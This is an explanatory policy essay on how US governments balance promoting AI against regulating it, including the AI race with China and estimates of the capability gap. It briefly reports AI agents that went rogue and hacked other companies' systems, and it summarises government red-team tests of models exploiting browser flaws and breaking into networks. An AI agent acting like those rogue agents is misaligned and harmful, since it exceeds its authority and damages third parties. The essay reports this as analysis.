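# Promoting AI leadership and regulating AI: can a government do both?

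## What it means for a government to promote AI and to restrain it

Governments that want a strong artificial intelligence (AI) industry usually also want limits on what it may do. The United States, China and the European Union all try to speed up AI development and have rules or agreements meant to prevent it from causing harm. The two aims interact most directly in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based and presidents of both parties have made leadership in AI a national goal.

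President Donald Trump sought both to promote AI and to restrain it on 29 September 2026. At the launch of a government chatbot, he promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. Later that day, he met the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House and signed a voluntary accord with them, in which they promised internal controls and outside audits. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, also report his view that the race with China has no second place. After the meeting, he renewed his support for quickly building data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Many communities object to the electricity these centers use. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the accord was a response to recent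 disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had gone rogue and hacked into other companies' systems.

The government asked for more AI, sooner, and for more care in building it. Whether those requests are compatible depends on the measures used to pursue each.

### Promotion, restraint and their tools

Promotion is state action meant to speed up the development or use of AI at home. Restraint is state action that limits, delays or sets conditions on the building, release or export of AI. A promise that a president extracts from companies counts as restraint even though it is not law, but it is a weak form. For example, TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention in the September accord of any consequence for a company that breaks it.

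Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train them on AI chips, which are processors that do huge numbers of calculations in parallel. A country without enough of these chips has trouble keeping up.

The table lists the main tools. Many of the examples come from the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's July 2025 strategy. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the plan in full as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Most of the plan's entries are recommendations to agencies, not completed actions.

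| Aim | Tool | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Removing rules | A search across all federal agencies for regulations that hinder AI, with a view to repeal |
| Promotion | Faster permits | Exemptions from full environmental review for data-center projects that normally do little damage |
| Promotion | Public land | Federal sites for data centers and the power plants that supply them |
| Promotion | Public purchasing | Access to frontier language models for all federal staff whose work could benefit |
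| Promotion | Subsidy | Federal funding for semiconductor factories under the CHIPS program |
| Promotion | Export support | Packages of American chips, models and software for allied countries, with help from federal lenders |
| Restraint | Duty to report | President Joe Biden's 2023 rule that developers tell the government about their largest training runs |
| Restraint | Testing | Checks of frontier models for weapons and hacking risks by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in partnership with developers |
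| Restraint | Export control | Limits on selling advanced AI chips to rival countries |
| Restraint | Conditions on public money | A requirement that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers |
| Restraint | Prohibition | The TAKE IT DOWN Act, against sexual deepfakes of people who did not consent |
| Restraint | Voluntary commitment | The accord of September 2026 |

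The list does not include a power to stop the release of a dangerous model. Senate negotiators were drafting one in September 2026, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### The American position since 2023

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. Biden committed his administration to "advance and govern" AI. The first of his eight principles was that AI must be safe and secure, and the second was that innovation and competition would let the United States lead.

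Biden's order restrained frontier developers mainly by requiring them to report to the government under the Defense Production Act, a law for steering industry in the interest of national defense. The requirement covered "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many settings, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and escaping human control by deception. Companies building these models had to report their training plans, who held the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to draw out dangerous behavior.

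Because those criteria are hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet, Biden set a provisional threshold based on computing power. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters had to report any with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. These rules required companies to give the government information, but not to get its permission before training or releasing a model.

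Biden also promoted AI. On 14 January 2025, in his last week in office, he signed a separate order on AI infrastructure, which Trump replaced that July, according to the legal notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

Trump revoked Biden's Order 14110 on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, as one of 78 orders and memoranda cancelled in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The two actions are easy to confuse, and Trump himself credited the repeal to the later order in December 2025, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Order 14179 replaced Biden's policy with one that aimed to "sustain and enhance America's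 global AI dominance". It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, suspend or rescind whatever stood in the way of that aim, and write an action plan within 180 days.

That plan came out on 23 July 2025. In its summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House called it a roadmap to win a race for global dominance, and Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* counted more than 90 policy actions in it. They fall under three pillars:

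- **Accelerate AI Innovation.** CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the stance here as clearly deregulatory. Besides the search for rules to repeal, the White House wanted a review of past Federal Trade Commission investigations that might burden AI companies, and less AI funding for states whose AI laws get in the way.
- **Build American AI Infrastructure.** This is the pillar of permits, land and electricity. Its premise is that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has built out its grid.
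- **Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security.** The White House wanted allies to buy American AI and rivals to go without the best chips.

Most of the restraints are in the third pillar, where five of the seven headings concern export controls, the testing of frontier models or biosecurity. The plan does more on safety than its wording suggests. The law firm Goodwin (2025) pointed out that the word "safety" occurs only once, in the phrase "safety-critical" in a passage on cybersecurity, but the White House also asked for research into how models work and for better ways to evaluate them, and it wanted DNA screening to be enforced instead of left to voluntary attestation. The restraints apply to foreign buyers of chips, laboratories that order DNA and, through the courts, people who submit faked evidence, but none would let an official delay the release of an American frontier model.

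In March 2025, the Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* predicted that Trump's framework would probably resemble Biden's, with executive orders on safety alongside measures for innovation. The testing continued in a cooperative form, but the general duty to report ended.

### Who decides

No single body controls the balance between promoting and restraining AI. The president can act fastest, but the next president can quickly cancel an executive order. *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, a paper supporting the plan from the free-market think tank R Street, warns that a later administration could easily undo many of the plan's measures and calls on Congress to act.

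A statute would last longer, but the Stimson Center noted in early 2025 that the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI, and in September 2026 senators were still negotiating one. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that members of both chambers had by then introduced dozens of bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. A bipartisan House draft from June would override state AI laws for three years, a step known as preemption. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate negotiators' draft also includes preemption, which would promote the industry, but in exchange it would restrain AI companies with a legal duty of care and the power to block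 unsafe models.

Agencies carry out orders and statutes, and they often rely on older laws to regulate AI. Brookings' *The global AI race*, a commentary from late 2024, notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can investigate discriminatory hiring software under the Civil Rights Act, and that the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, in August 2024. When such disputes reach the courts, judges decide how far the older laws apply.

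States also pass AI laws. The Senate declined to stop them in July 2025, when it removed a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill, as Construction Dive reported. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterm elections of November 2026 will not end this patchwork, though they could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. A president can therefore promote AI while a state legislature restrains it, without anyone having planned for both.

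### Where the aims conflict, and where they do not

Promotion and restraint can conflict in their goals, in their tools or in their timing, and the remedies differ.

Two goals conflict when achieving more of one means achieving less of the other, whichever measures the government picks. If promotion means having the most powerful models as early as possible, each month that a developer spends on extra tests shortens the national lead, the time by which one country's best models are ahead of a rival's. The day before the September accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, as Rugaber and colleagues note. A government that wanted the model released immediately and also wanted it to be safe could not have had both that week.

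People who see the matter this way tend to rank one aim above the other. American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* accepts that regulation will be important but insists that it must not come "at the expense of innovation", which leaves little room for regulation where the two conflict. The Brookings commentary argues in more detail that reporting duties and compliance costs would weaken American companies against China, and that existing law already covers many immediate harms. It also expected AI to remain narrow and incapable of large-scale autonomous action, but less than two years later two leading developers were reporting rogue agents. The argument about costs does not depend on that forecast.

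The severity of the conflict also depends on what "leadership" means. The White House wants the country to have the most powerful systems and to lead in putting AI to use. A delay for testing plainly hurts the first goal but may help the second.

In a conflict of tools, the goals could coexist, but one measure undoes another. In the Action Plan, for example, the White House encourages open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and modify, because start-ups and researchers can use them freely. It also wants officials to check whether frontier models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and it wants to deny adversaries the chips for advanced AI. But an adversary who downloads a finished model needs only enough chips to run it, not to train it, and a user who can modify a model may be able to remove its safeguards. Better design could ease this conflict. The government could,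 for instance, favor open release only for models that had passed certain tests, but the plan lets developers decide whether to release their models openly.

Promoting AI now can make it harder to restrain later. The White House wrote in the plan that AI is too important to smother in bureaucracy "at this early stage", and the signatories of the September accord allowed that its steps might become law "over time". Both leave binding rules for later, but some effects of promotion in the meantime are hard to reverse. Nobody can recall model weights once they are published. Investment in data centers has already lifted growth and share prices, so a later limit on AI would cost more people money than an early one. The industry also gains political influence. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee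 aligned with Trump. The size of a donation doesn't prove that it changes policy, but it suggests who would have access to policymakers when they considered tighter rules.

Early restraint can do similar damage to later promotion if compliance costs drive out the small companies that would have grown into competitors. Careless promotion can also make later promotion harder. The Stimson Center argues that releasing models fast at the expense of safety would bring accidents and then a public backlash. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026 found some sign of that mood: 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development.

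Some measures both promote AI and restrain it. In its Action Plan, the White House identified slow adoption, more than any shortage of models, as what holds AI back, especially in fields such as healthcare. It attributed this partly to distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk. Of these, only complicated regulation is a complaint about too many rules. A hospital with no standard for judging an AI tool has good reason not to buy it, so a testing standard would impose a requirement on sellers but also help them sell. Similarly, a security rule that makes developers guard their model weights costs them money, but it also makes it harder for a rival to steal the weights and catch up.

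The Stimson Center extends the point to the whole country, arguing that public trust in the safety of American AI will lead more people to adopt it and so keep the United States competitive. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from surveys of attitudes, which do not measure the effect of trust on adoption. Trust also matters more for using AI than for building it. A standard that reassures hospitals gives a laboratory little reason to hold back a dangerous model that no customer has seen, and for that model the two goals conflict as much as before.

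## The argument that regulation would lose the race with China

A common objection to regulating AI in the United States is that China would then overtake it. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, names the belief behind this objection the Regulation Sacrifice: to win the AI race, a nation must give up safety oversight. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, thinks the belief is mistaken, but he sets it out more exactly than most of the people who hold it. In his account it rests on three premises:

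1. A lead lasts. A burst of speed under light rules opens a gap that rivals cannot quickly close.
2. Rules slow development appreciably. Licensing, compulsory testing and disclosure cost developers enough time to matter in the race.
3. The speed gained is worth more to national security than the oversight lost. Reaching the frontier first brings advantages that outweigh the new dangers of building AI fast and with few checks.

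The conclusion is that governments should put off or dilute regulation until the lead is secure. A small sum shows why it needs all three premises. Suppose that a set of rules delays American developers by *d* months, that each month of lead is worth *v* to national security, and that the rules are themselves worth *r*, because they prevent some accidents, thefts and attacks. Dropping the rules then pays only if

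*d* × *v* > *r*

If the rules hardly slow anyone, *d* is close to zero and the country gains almost nothing by giving up oversight. If rivals catch up before anyone can use the lead, *v* is small. Even if the delay is real and the lead is useful, *r* may still be larger, for instance if the rules would keep a rival from stealing the model.

Abiri allows that a lead of only a year could justify the sacrifice if it brought something decisive, such as a breakthrough in defense. So durability matters mainly because it is one of the things that can make a month of lead valuable. Many people also make the argument more because they fear losing the American lead than because they hope to extend it. They have to assume that a Chinese lead would last, which is hard to reconcile with believing that American leads disappear within months.

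### Who makes the argument

On 13 September 2026, the day after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in AI, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins". He also said that winning would help to deal with the technology's risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He did not rule out guardrails, and sixteen days later he signed the voluntary accord. House Speaker Mike Johnson was more open to safety measures, but he too wanted none that would make the country lose its edge over China. Trump had already made the same argument to state legislatures in November 2025. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025) reports his warning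 that a mass of separate state rules would let China win.

David Sacks, the investor who was Trump's AI adviser, made this argument in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. Biden's executive order, he wrote, had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". The order's reporting duty seems unlikely to have delayed them by many months. By September 2026 Sacks was making the narrower objection that the state should not impose caution that companies could choose for themselves. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes him telling companies that if their unreleased models frightened them, they could slow down without anyone's permission. He suspected them of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors.

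Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In the same speech, which Abiri quotes, he warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and surveillance.

An essay by economists at the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University, gives the fullest version of this argument. They note that China resisted railroads and factories in the nineteenth century because it feared social upheaval, and that within decades other countries were richer and better armed. They argue that the United States would repeat the mistake if it regulated AI as though the rest of the world would wait. They add that heavy rules would protect today's largest companies from new competitors. The railroad comparison is weaker than it looks, because China held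 back a whole technology for decades, while most of the rules being discussed would delay particular models by weeks or months.

These people would all keep some rules. The Hoover economists ask for clear guidelines on accountability and for tests of fairness, and Vance objected only to excessive regulation. They agree that when a rule conflicts with speed, speed should come first. This position is milder than the wholesale dismantling of oversight that Abiri sometimes attributes to the other side, and harder to refute, because it leaves open how much regulation is too much.

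AI companies have also made this argument. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and both OpenAI and Google asked for relief from state laws. Their commercial interest in making the argument is a reason to check it, but does not make it false.

### How the framing spread

Race framing, which describes AI development as a contest that one nation will win, is older than ChatGPT. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, traces it through two earlier regulatory disputes that had little to do with frontier models.

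The argument that regulation would help China has also been made in disputes over antitrust law. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing in 2018 included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued in a paper that a set of House antitrust bills posed dangers to national security. Twelve former security officials then signed a letter making a similar argument, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations linked to or funded by big technology companies.

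The other dispute was over privacy. Zuckerberg warned that requiring consent for facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones, and in 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the AI race in opposing a federal privacy bill. The institute points out that the picture of an unregulated China was wrong in both disputes. At the time, Beijing was tightening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent and building up its own data protection law.

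This history is a good reason to ask for evidence when someone cites competition with China as an argument against regulation. It does not show that the argument is wrong for frontier models, which matter more directly to military power than Facebook's market share does. According to later work by the AI Now Institute, the companies called themselves "pro-regulation" throughout 2023, then quickly changed course as power shifted in Washington.

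Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied how such ideas entered Congress by analyzing six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then grouped passages from the hearings by theme to identify assumptions that speakers shared. Industry witnesses repeatedly assumed that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies advance the nation's values and interests. Senators took up these assumptions. Leach calls the third assumption AI nationalism. For example, a senior scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia told senators to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead", and Senator Chris Coons worried about AI that would reinforce the values of the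 Chinese Communist Party.

Leach quotes representative passages but does not count how often each theme appeared or was disputed, so the study shows that the ideas were present but not how dominant they were. The description of the witnesses as overwhelmingly from industry is also slightly overstated, since the study's own list classes eight of the 21 as technology industry alone and five more as having some present or past tie to it.

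Leach also sees a contradiction in the testimony, because witnesses called AI unstoppable but also so fragile that strict rules would stall it. Someone who believes in the race could answer that AI's progress may be unstoppable worldwide even if one country could easily lose its share of it.

Fear of China also leads people to demand rules. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, called China surpassing the United States the "biggest risk" of AI in June 2026, and an article reproduced by Senator Banks's office (2026) notes that the administration keeps strict export controls on advanced chips for the same reason. Anthropic cited China's progress in its 2025 advice to the White House, when it asked for a government able to test any powerful model quickly. In June 2026 the administration also banned two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks. Garekar reports that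 officials feared users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and that they had to use export control law, which was meant for foreign rivals, because no AI safety law existed. The race with China is therefore an argument against rules that slow American companies but also an argument for rules that keep capabilities out of other hands, even though the same rule can have both effects.

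### How large the American lead is

Abiri's main evidence that leads do not last comes from the 2025 edition of the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford. The Index uses scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Arena scores work like chess ratings, so a 1.7% lead, or 24 points at a rating of about 1,400, means that voters would prefer the American model in about 53% of these short exchanges.

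That figure is almost two years old, and later estimates disagree. Some give the difference between the two countries' best scores as a percentage. These include estimates from the 2026 AI Index, summarized in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026); the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, cited in ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026); and the state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The research group Epoch AI, the federal testing center CAISI (2026), and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, measure the gap in months. The newest scores, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, appear in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") by the AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026).

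| Period | What the estimate compares | American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | An index that combines many benchmarks | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| March 2026 | Best models in the AI Index | 2.7% | The Next Web |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, some of them private | About 8 months | CAISI |
| June 2026 | Performance of leading models | 6%, after 10% to 15% over the previous year | ChinaTechNews |
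| July 2026 | Kimi K3, overall judgment | At least 4 months, best guess 6 | Mowshowitz |
| October 2026 | Top models | About 3% | China Daily |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, best model of each country | 65 points to 47 | Qi |

The percentages suggest near parity, and Business Today (2026) quotes the AI Index itself as calling the gap "effectively closed". The estimates in months suggest a steady American lead of half a year or more. CAISI's method helps to explain the difference. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

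*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then finds the American model that matches the Chinese model's capability and counts the months since the American model's release. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked as good as American models that were two months old.

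The result depends heavily on which tests are used. On a set of hard science questions, V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On hacking challenges, they scored 32% and 71%. It is hard to tell how far apart two models are when both score close to full marks, and developers may tune their models, deliberately or not, to public benchmarks. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 would solve more than nine in ten of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. CAISI is part of a government that wants to be ahead, and outsiders cannot check its private tests. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and Epoch AI's average is close to CAISI's estimate.

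In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and for some weeks America seemed to have lost its lead in AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi had beaten Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the month before, in Arena's text ranking and cost 40% less. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. Mowshowitz disagreed. He thought Kimi probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use.

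Since then the measured gap has widened. In late October, Artificial Analysis added real software engineering, research tasks and more private questions to its index. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, now ranks twelfth. Qi notes that the same model ranked fourth under the old version, so part of the change comes from the revised index. Qi thinks the new version is better because people now want models for long and difficult tasks. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

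As of December 2026, the United States appears to lead China by roughly four to nine months among released models, and by more in hacking and long software tasks than in conversation. Abiri is right that China matches each American capability fairly soon; by Epoch AI's measure, it has never taken more than 14 months. But by the same measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. The United States kept its lead both while Biden's reporting duty was in force and after Trump repealed it, but so many other things changed over those years that nobody can credit the lead to either policy.

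### How a lead erodes and what could preserve it

Followers benefit because a given capability keeps getting cheaper to build. Abiri reports that the price of running a model of fixed quality fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. DeepSeek said it spent about $6 million on training the model that startled Washington in January 2025, compared with roughly $100 million for its American competitors, though its full development costs were probably much higher. A follower also knows which goals are attainable and can skip the leader's failed experiments.

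Much of the knowledge is shared openly. Researchers publish their methods, and some developers release open-weight models. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the best open models four months behind the best closed ones. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, found prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models, so American and Chinese developers borrow from each other. People also take their knowledge with them when they move, and a confidentiality agreement can protect a document better than it can protect an engineer's general know-how. Abiri reports that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China.

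American companies complain most about distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The developer only has to be able to send the stronger model many questions, and doesn't need access to its weights. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 is partly distilled. Qi reports that American companies are now trying to prevent distillation and force their competitors to rely on their own data, chips and training methods.

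The United States has some advantages that are hard to copy. Abiri puts American AI computing capacity at about ten times China's. Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, found that experts who measured the American lead in models in months still saw a commanding lead in chips. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* describes a congressional hearing at which Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of a policy organization, called computing power the most important input to winning. Abiri doubts that chip controls can preserve the gap, because Chinese engineers learned to be efficient when chips were scarce. He wrote before China's setbacks of autumn 2026, which Ahmed attributes partly to those controls.

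A company can also hold back its strongest model. Outsiders can't distill a model they can't query, and comparisons of released models will then understate the company's lead. Qi thinks recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, may matter more than any of these factors. A company that does this with the strongest model will improve faster than one that uses a weaker model, and the gap could grow by itself. If so, the past three years would be a poor guide to the next few.

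Like rules for guarding model weights, chip controls and a crackdown on distillation are restraints that help to preserve a lead. Chip controls limit what American companies may sell, and a crackdown on distillation limits whom they may serve. So someone who believes that leads can last has a reason to want all three, even while opposing other rules.

The current gap is also a poor measure of how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer propose asking how large the gap would be if the United States did slow down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. An American pause would in time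 slow the derived part as well. For example, if half of China's progress were derived (an invented figure), a three-month pause would shorten the lead by about six weeks. Nobody has measured the real share, but tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a great deal and is comparatively easy to stop.

### What a lead of some months could buy

The clearest military evidence concerns hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had Kimi K3 and leading American models try to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs inside the Chrome browser. The most capable American models turned an average of 20 flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi turned none into such attacks. The testers also had the models try to break into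 a simulated company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi reached step 17 of 32 and the best American models reached step 28.5.

For some months, then, American agencies could find weaknesses that a Chinese model would miss, and repair or exploit them. This advantage is the best support for Trump's view that winning the race helps with the risks. But it is brief, since Kimi completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, which no openly available model could have been expected to do a year earlier. Defenders benefit only if they make the repairs in time. A lead in models also does not by itself give an army better weapons, because armed forces usually take years to buy and field new systems.

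A much larger claim is that the first country to build AI with general human-level ability would gain lasting dominance, which would justify almost any sacrifice to keep even a short lead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how officials in the Biden years took up this idea of a "decisive strategic advantage". In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 gives a concrete version, in which whoever first controls superhuman programmers has a gigantic strategic advantage. A skeptic whose essay appears on Longterm Wiki asks what exactly would happen in the months before a rival caught up to put the winner in a different category. Believers can point to self-improving AI or to cyberattacks that disable a rival's laboratories. Both are possible. Three years of American leads have produced nothing similar, but no country had crossed the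 threshold in those years. The whole argument depends mainly on this claim, and those who accept it can dismiss most evidence about how fast ordinary capabilities spread.

The economic stakes are easier to see, but they depend less on being first. The Hoover economists say AI already adds more than $400 billion to the American economy. Most such gains come from using AI, and a company can use a model that is half a year behind the best. Many buyers may prefer such a model. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with the closest American model in price and ability, V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of Chinese ones, each strong enough to change prices. But companies that sell the best models earn money to develop the next generation, and customers who build their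 systems around one supplier are slow to switch, so a lead could last longer in sales than in capability.

Politicians also hope that the country leading in AI will write the world's rules. Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, warned in 2023 that China could leap ahead and "set the rules of the game for AI". That influence does depend on having products that others want, but a government that wants to run a model on its own computers cares more about price and openness than about a few months' difference in quality. A country that delays its own rules also has fewer to offer as a standard.

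Several dangers remain whichever country is ahead. The AI agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 belonged to American developers, and with a longer lead, such failures would simply have happened in the United States first. A lead does not stop an American customer from misusing an American model, and a more advanced model is a better target for thieves. Abiri sorts these dangers by time horizon, from cyberattacks and disinformation to biological weapons and then systems that nobody controls, and concludes that racing makes each one worse.

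He gives too little weight to the limits of American law. The testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights. No rule on American developers would have changed that. In the inequality *d* × *v* > *r*, *r* should count only the dangers that American rules can reduce, which include failures and thefts at American companies but not the misuse of a Chinese model. By that measure, some rules, such as a requirement to guard weights, still seem to impose a small burden for what they protect. The case for a long delay before every release is less clear.

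### The reply that a responsible leader is safer

Some people accept all these dangers and still want the United States to stay ahead. They argue that if someone is going to build very powerful AI, a careful developer in a democracy should do it before a careless one under an authoritarian government does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Senate in 2023 that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries who do not share American values. By September 2026 he was asking for a joint slowdown, but he still wanted democratic governments to coordinate it and to negotiate with China.

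The reply has some support. Kimi K3's weak safeguards suggest that at least one leading Chinese developer took less care to prevent hacking than its American competitors, whose public models refuse more hacking requests. A government that jails its critics may also use powerful AI in ways that no safety test would prevent.

But this is an argument for having a careful leader, and the Regulation Sacrifice would make the leader less careful. Regulators usually choose between a lead of, say, seven months with few checks and a lead of five months with more of them, and seldom between an American and a Chinese lead. *Regulate or Compete?*, an essay on American policy toward China, likewise argues that the American lead and the risks of AI both seem large enough to justify guardrails, even if they hinder innovation somewhat.

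That conclusion depends on a comfortable lead, whereas Abiri defends regulation by arguing that leads are short. Both arguments can support moderate rules, but a shrinking lead strengthens Abiri's case that speed gains little and weakens the case that the country has time to wait. It also makes each remaining month more valuable to anyone who expects a decisive breakthrough. A government that wants to be a responsible leader would have to decide how many months of its lead it is willing to give up for testing and security. Trump, Sacks, Vance and the Hoover economists do not give a number in the statements above.

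## How much regulation slows innovation

Regulation shortens a country's lead only by as much as it delays developers. In the inequality above, that delay is *d*, and people who want to drop the rules assume it is large. Abiri thinks well-designed rules often speed up innovation. Economists have measured how rules affect innovation in other industries, and their results fully support neither view.

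### How a rule can slow a company or help it

The most familiar cost is paperwork. A company has to hire lawyers, write documents and keep records, and much of this work costs about the same whether it has ten customers or ten million. A large company can easily absorb these fixed costs, but they can keep a small one out of the market, which leaves the large one with less competition. Compliance may also take engineers away from research. Mandatory tests before release delay a product even when the tests are cheap, and a ban on a product wastes everything the company spent developing it.

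Rules can also help innovation by building trust, preventing accidents that would provoke a backlash, and setting a common standard that creates a larger market. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026) gives the example of GSM, the mobile phone standard that the European Union made compulsory while the United States let several standards compete. Nokia and Ericsson then became world leaders in network equipment in the 1990s, though they had helped to develop GSM, so the rule suited strengths they already had.

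Finally, a rule can push a company to invent something. The economist Michael Porter argued in 1991 that even strict environmental rules can do this, and economists have since debated several versions of his claim, known as the Porter hypothesis. Let *c* be the cost of complying with a rule and *o* the value of what a company invents in response. In the terms that Meyers and de Streel use, the narrow version holds only that rules change the direction of innovation. The weak version is that they cause some inventions that would not otherwise have happened, so that *o* > 0. The strong version is that companies, and perhaps the whole economy, become more productive, which requires roughly that

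*o* > *c*

Under the strong version, regulation prompts inventions that more than pay for themselves, but a company should not need a regulator to make it look for those. However, managers do overlook things, and some inventions are profitable only if other companies change at the same time. Meyers and de Streel find reasonable evidence for the narrow and weak versions and call the strong one more controversial, though some reviews that pool many studies support it.

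According to Abiri's summary, a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could lead companies to invent cleaner technologies. AI safety rules seem likely to lead developers to invent better safeguards in the same way, but better safeguards do not make the next model arrive sooner. Small added costs may also matter more in AI, because developers are competing with foreign rivals over leads of a few months, and factories usually are not.

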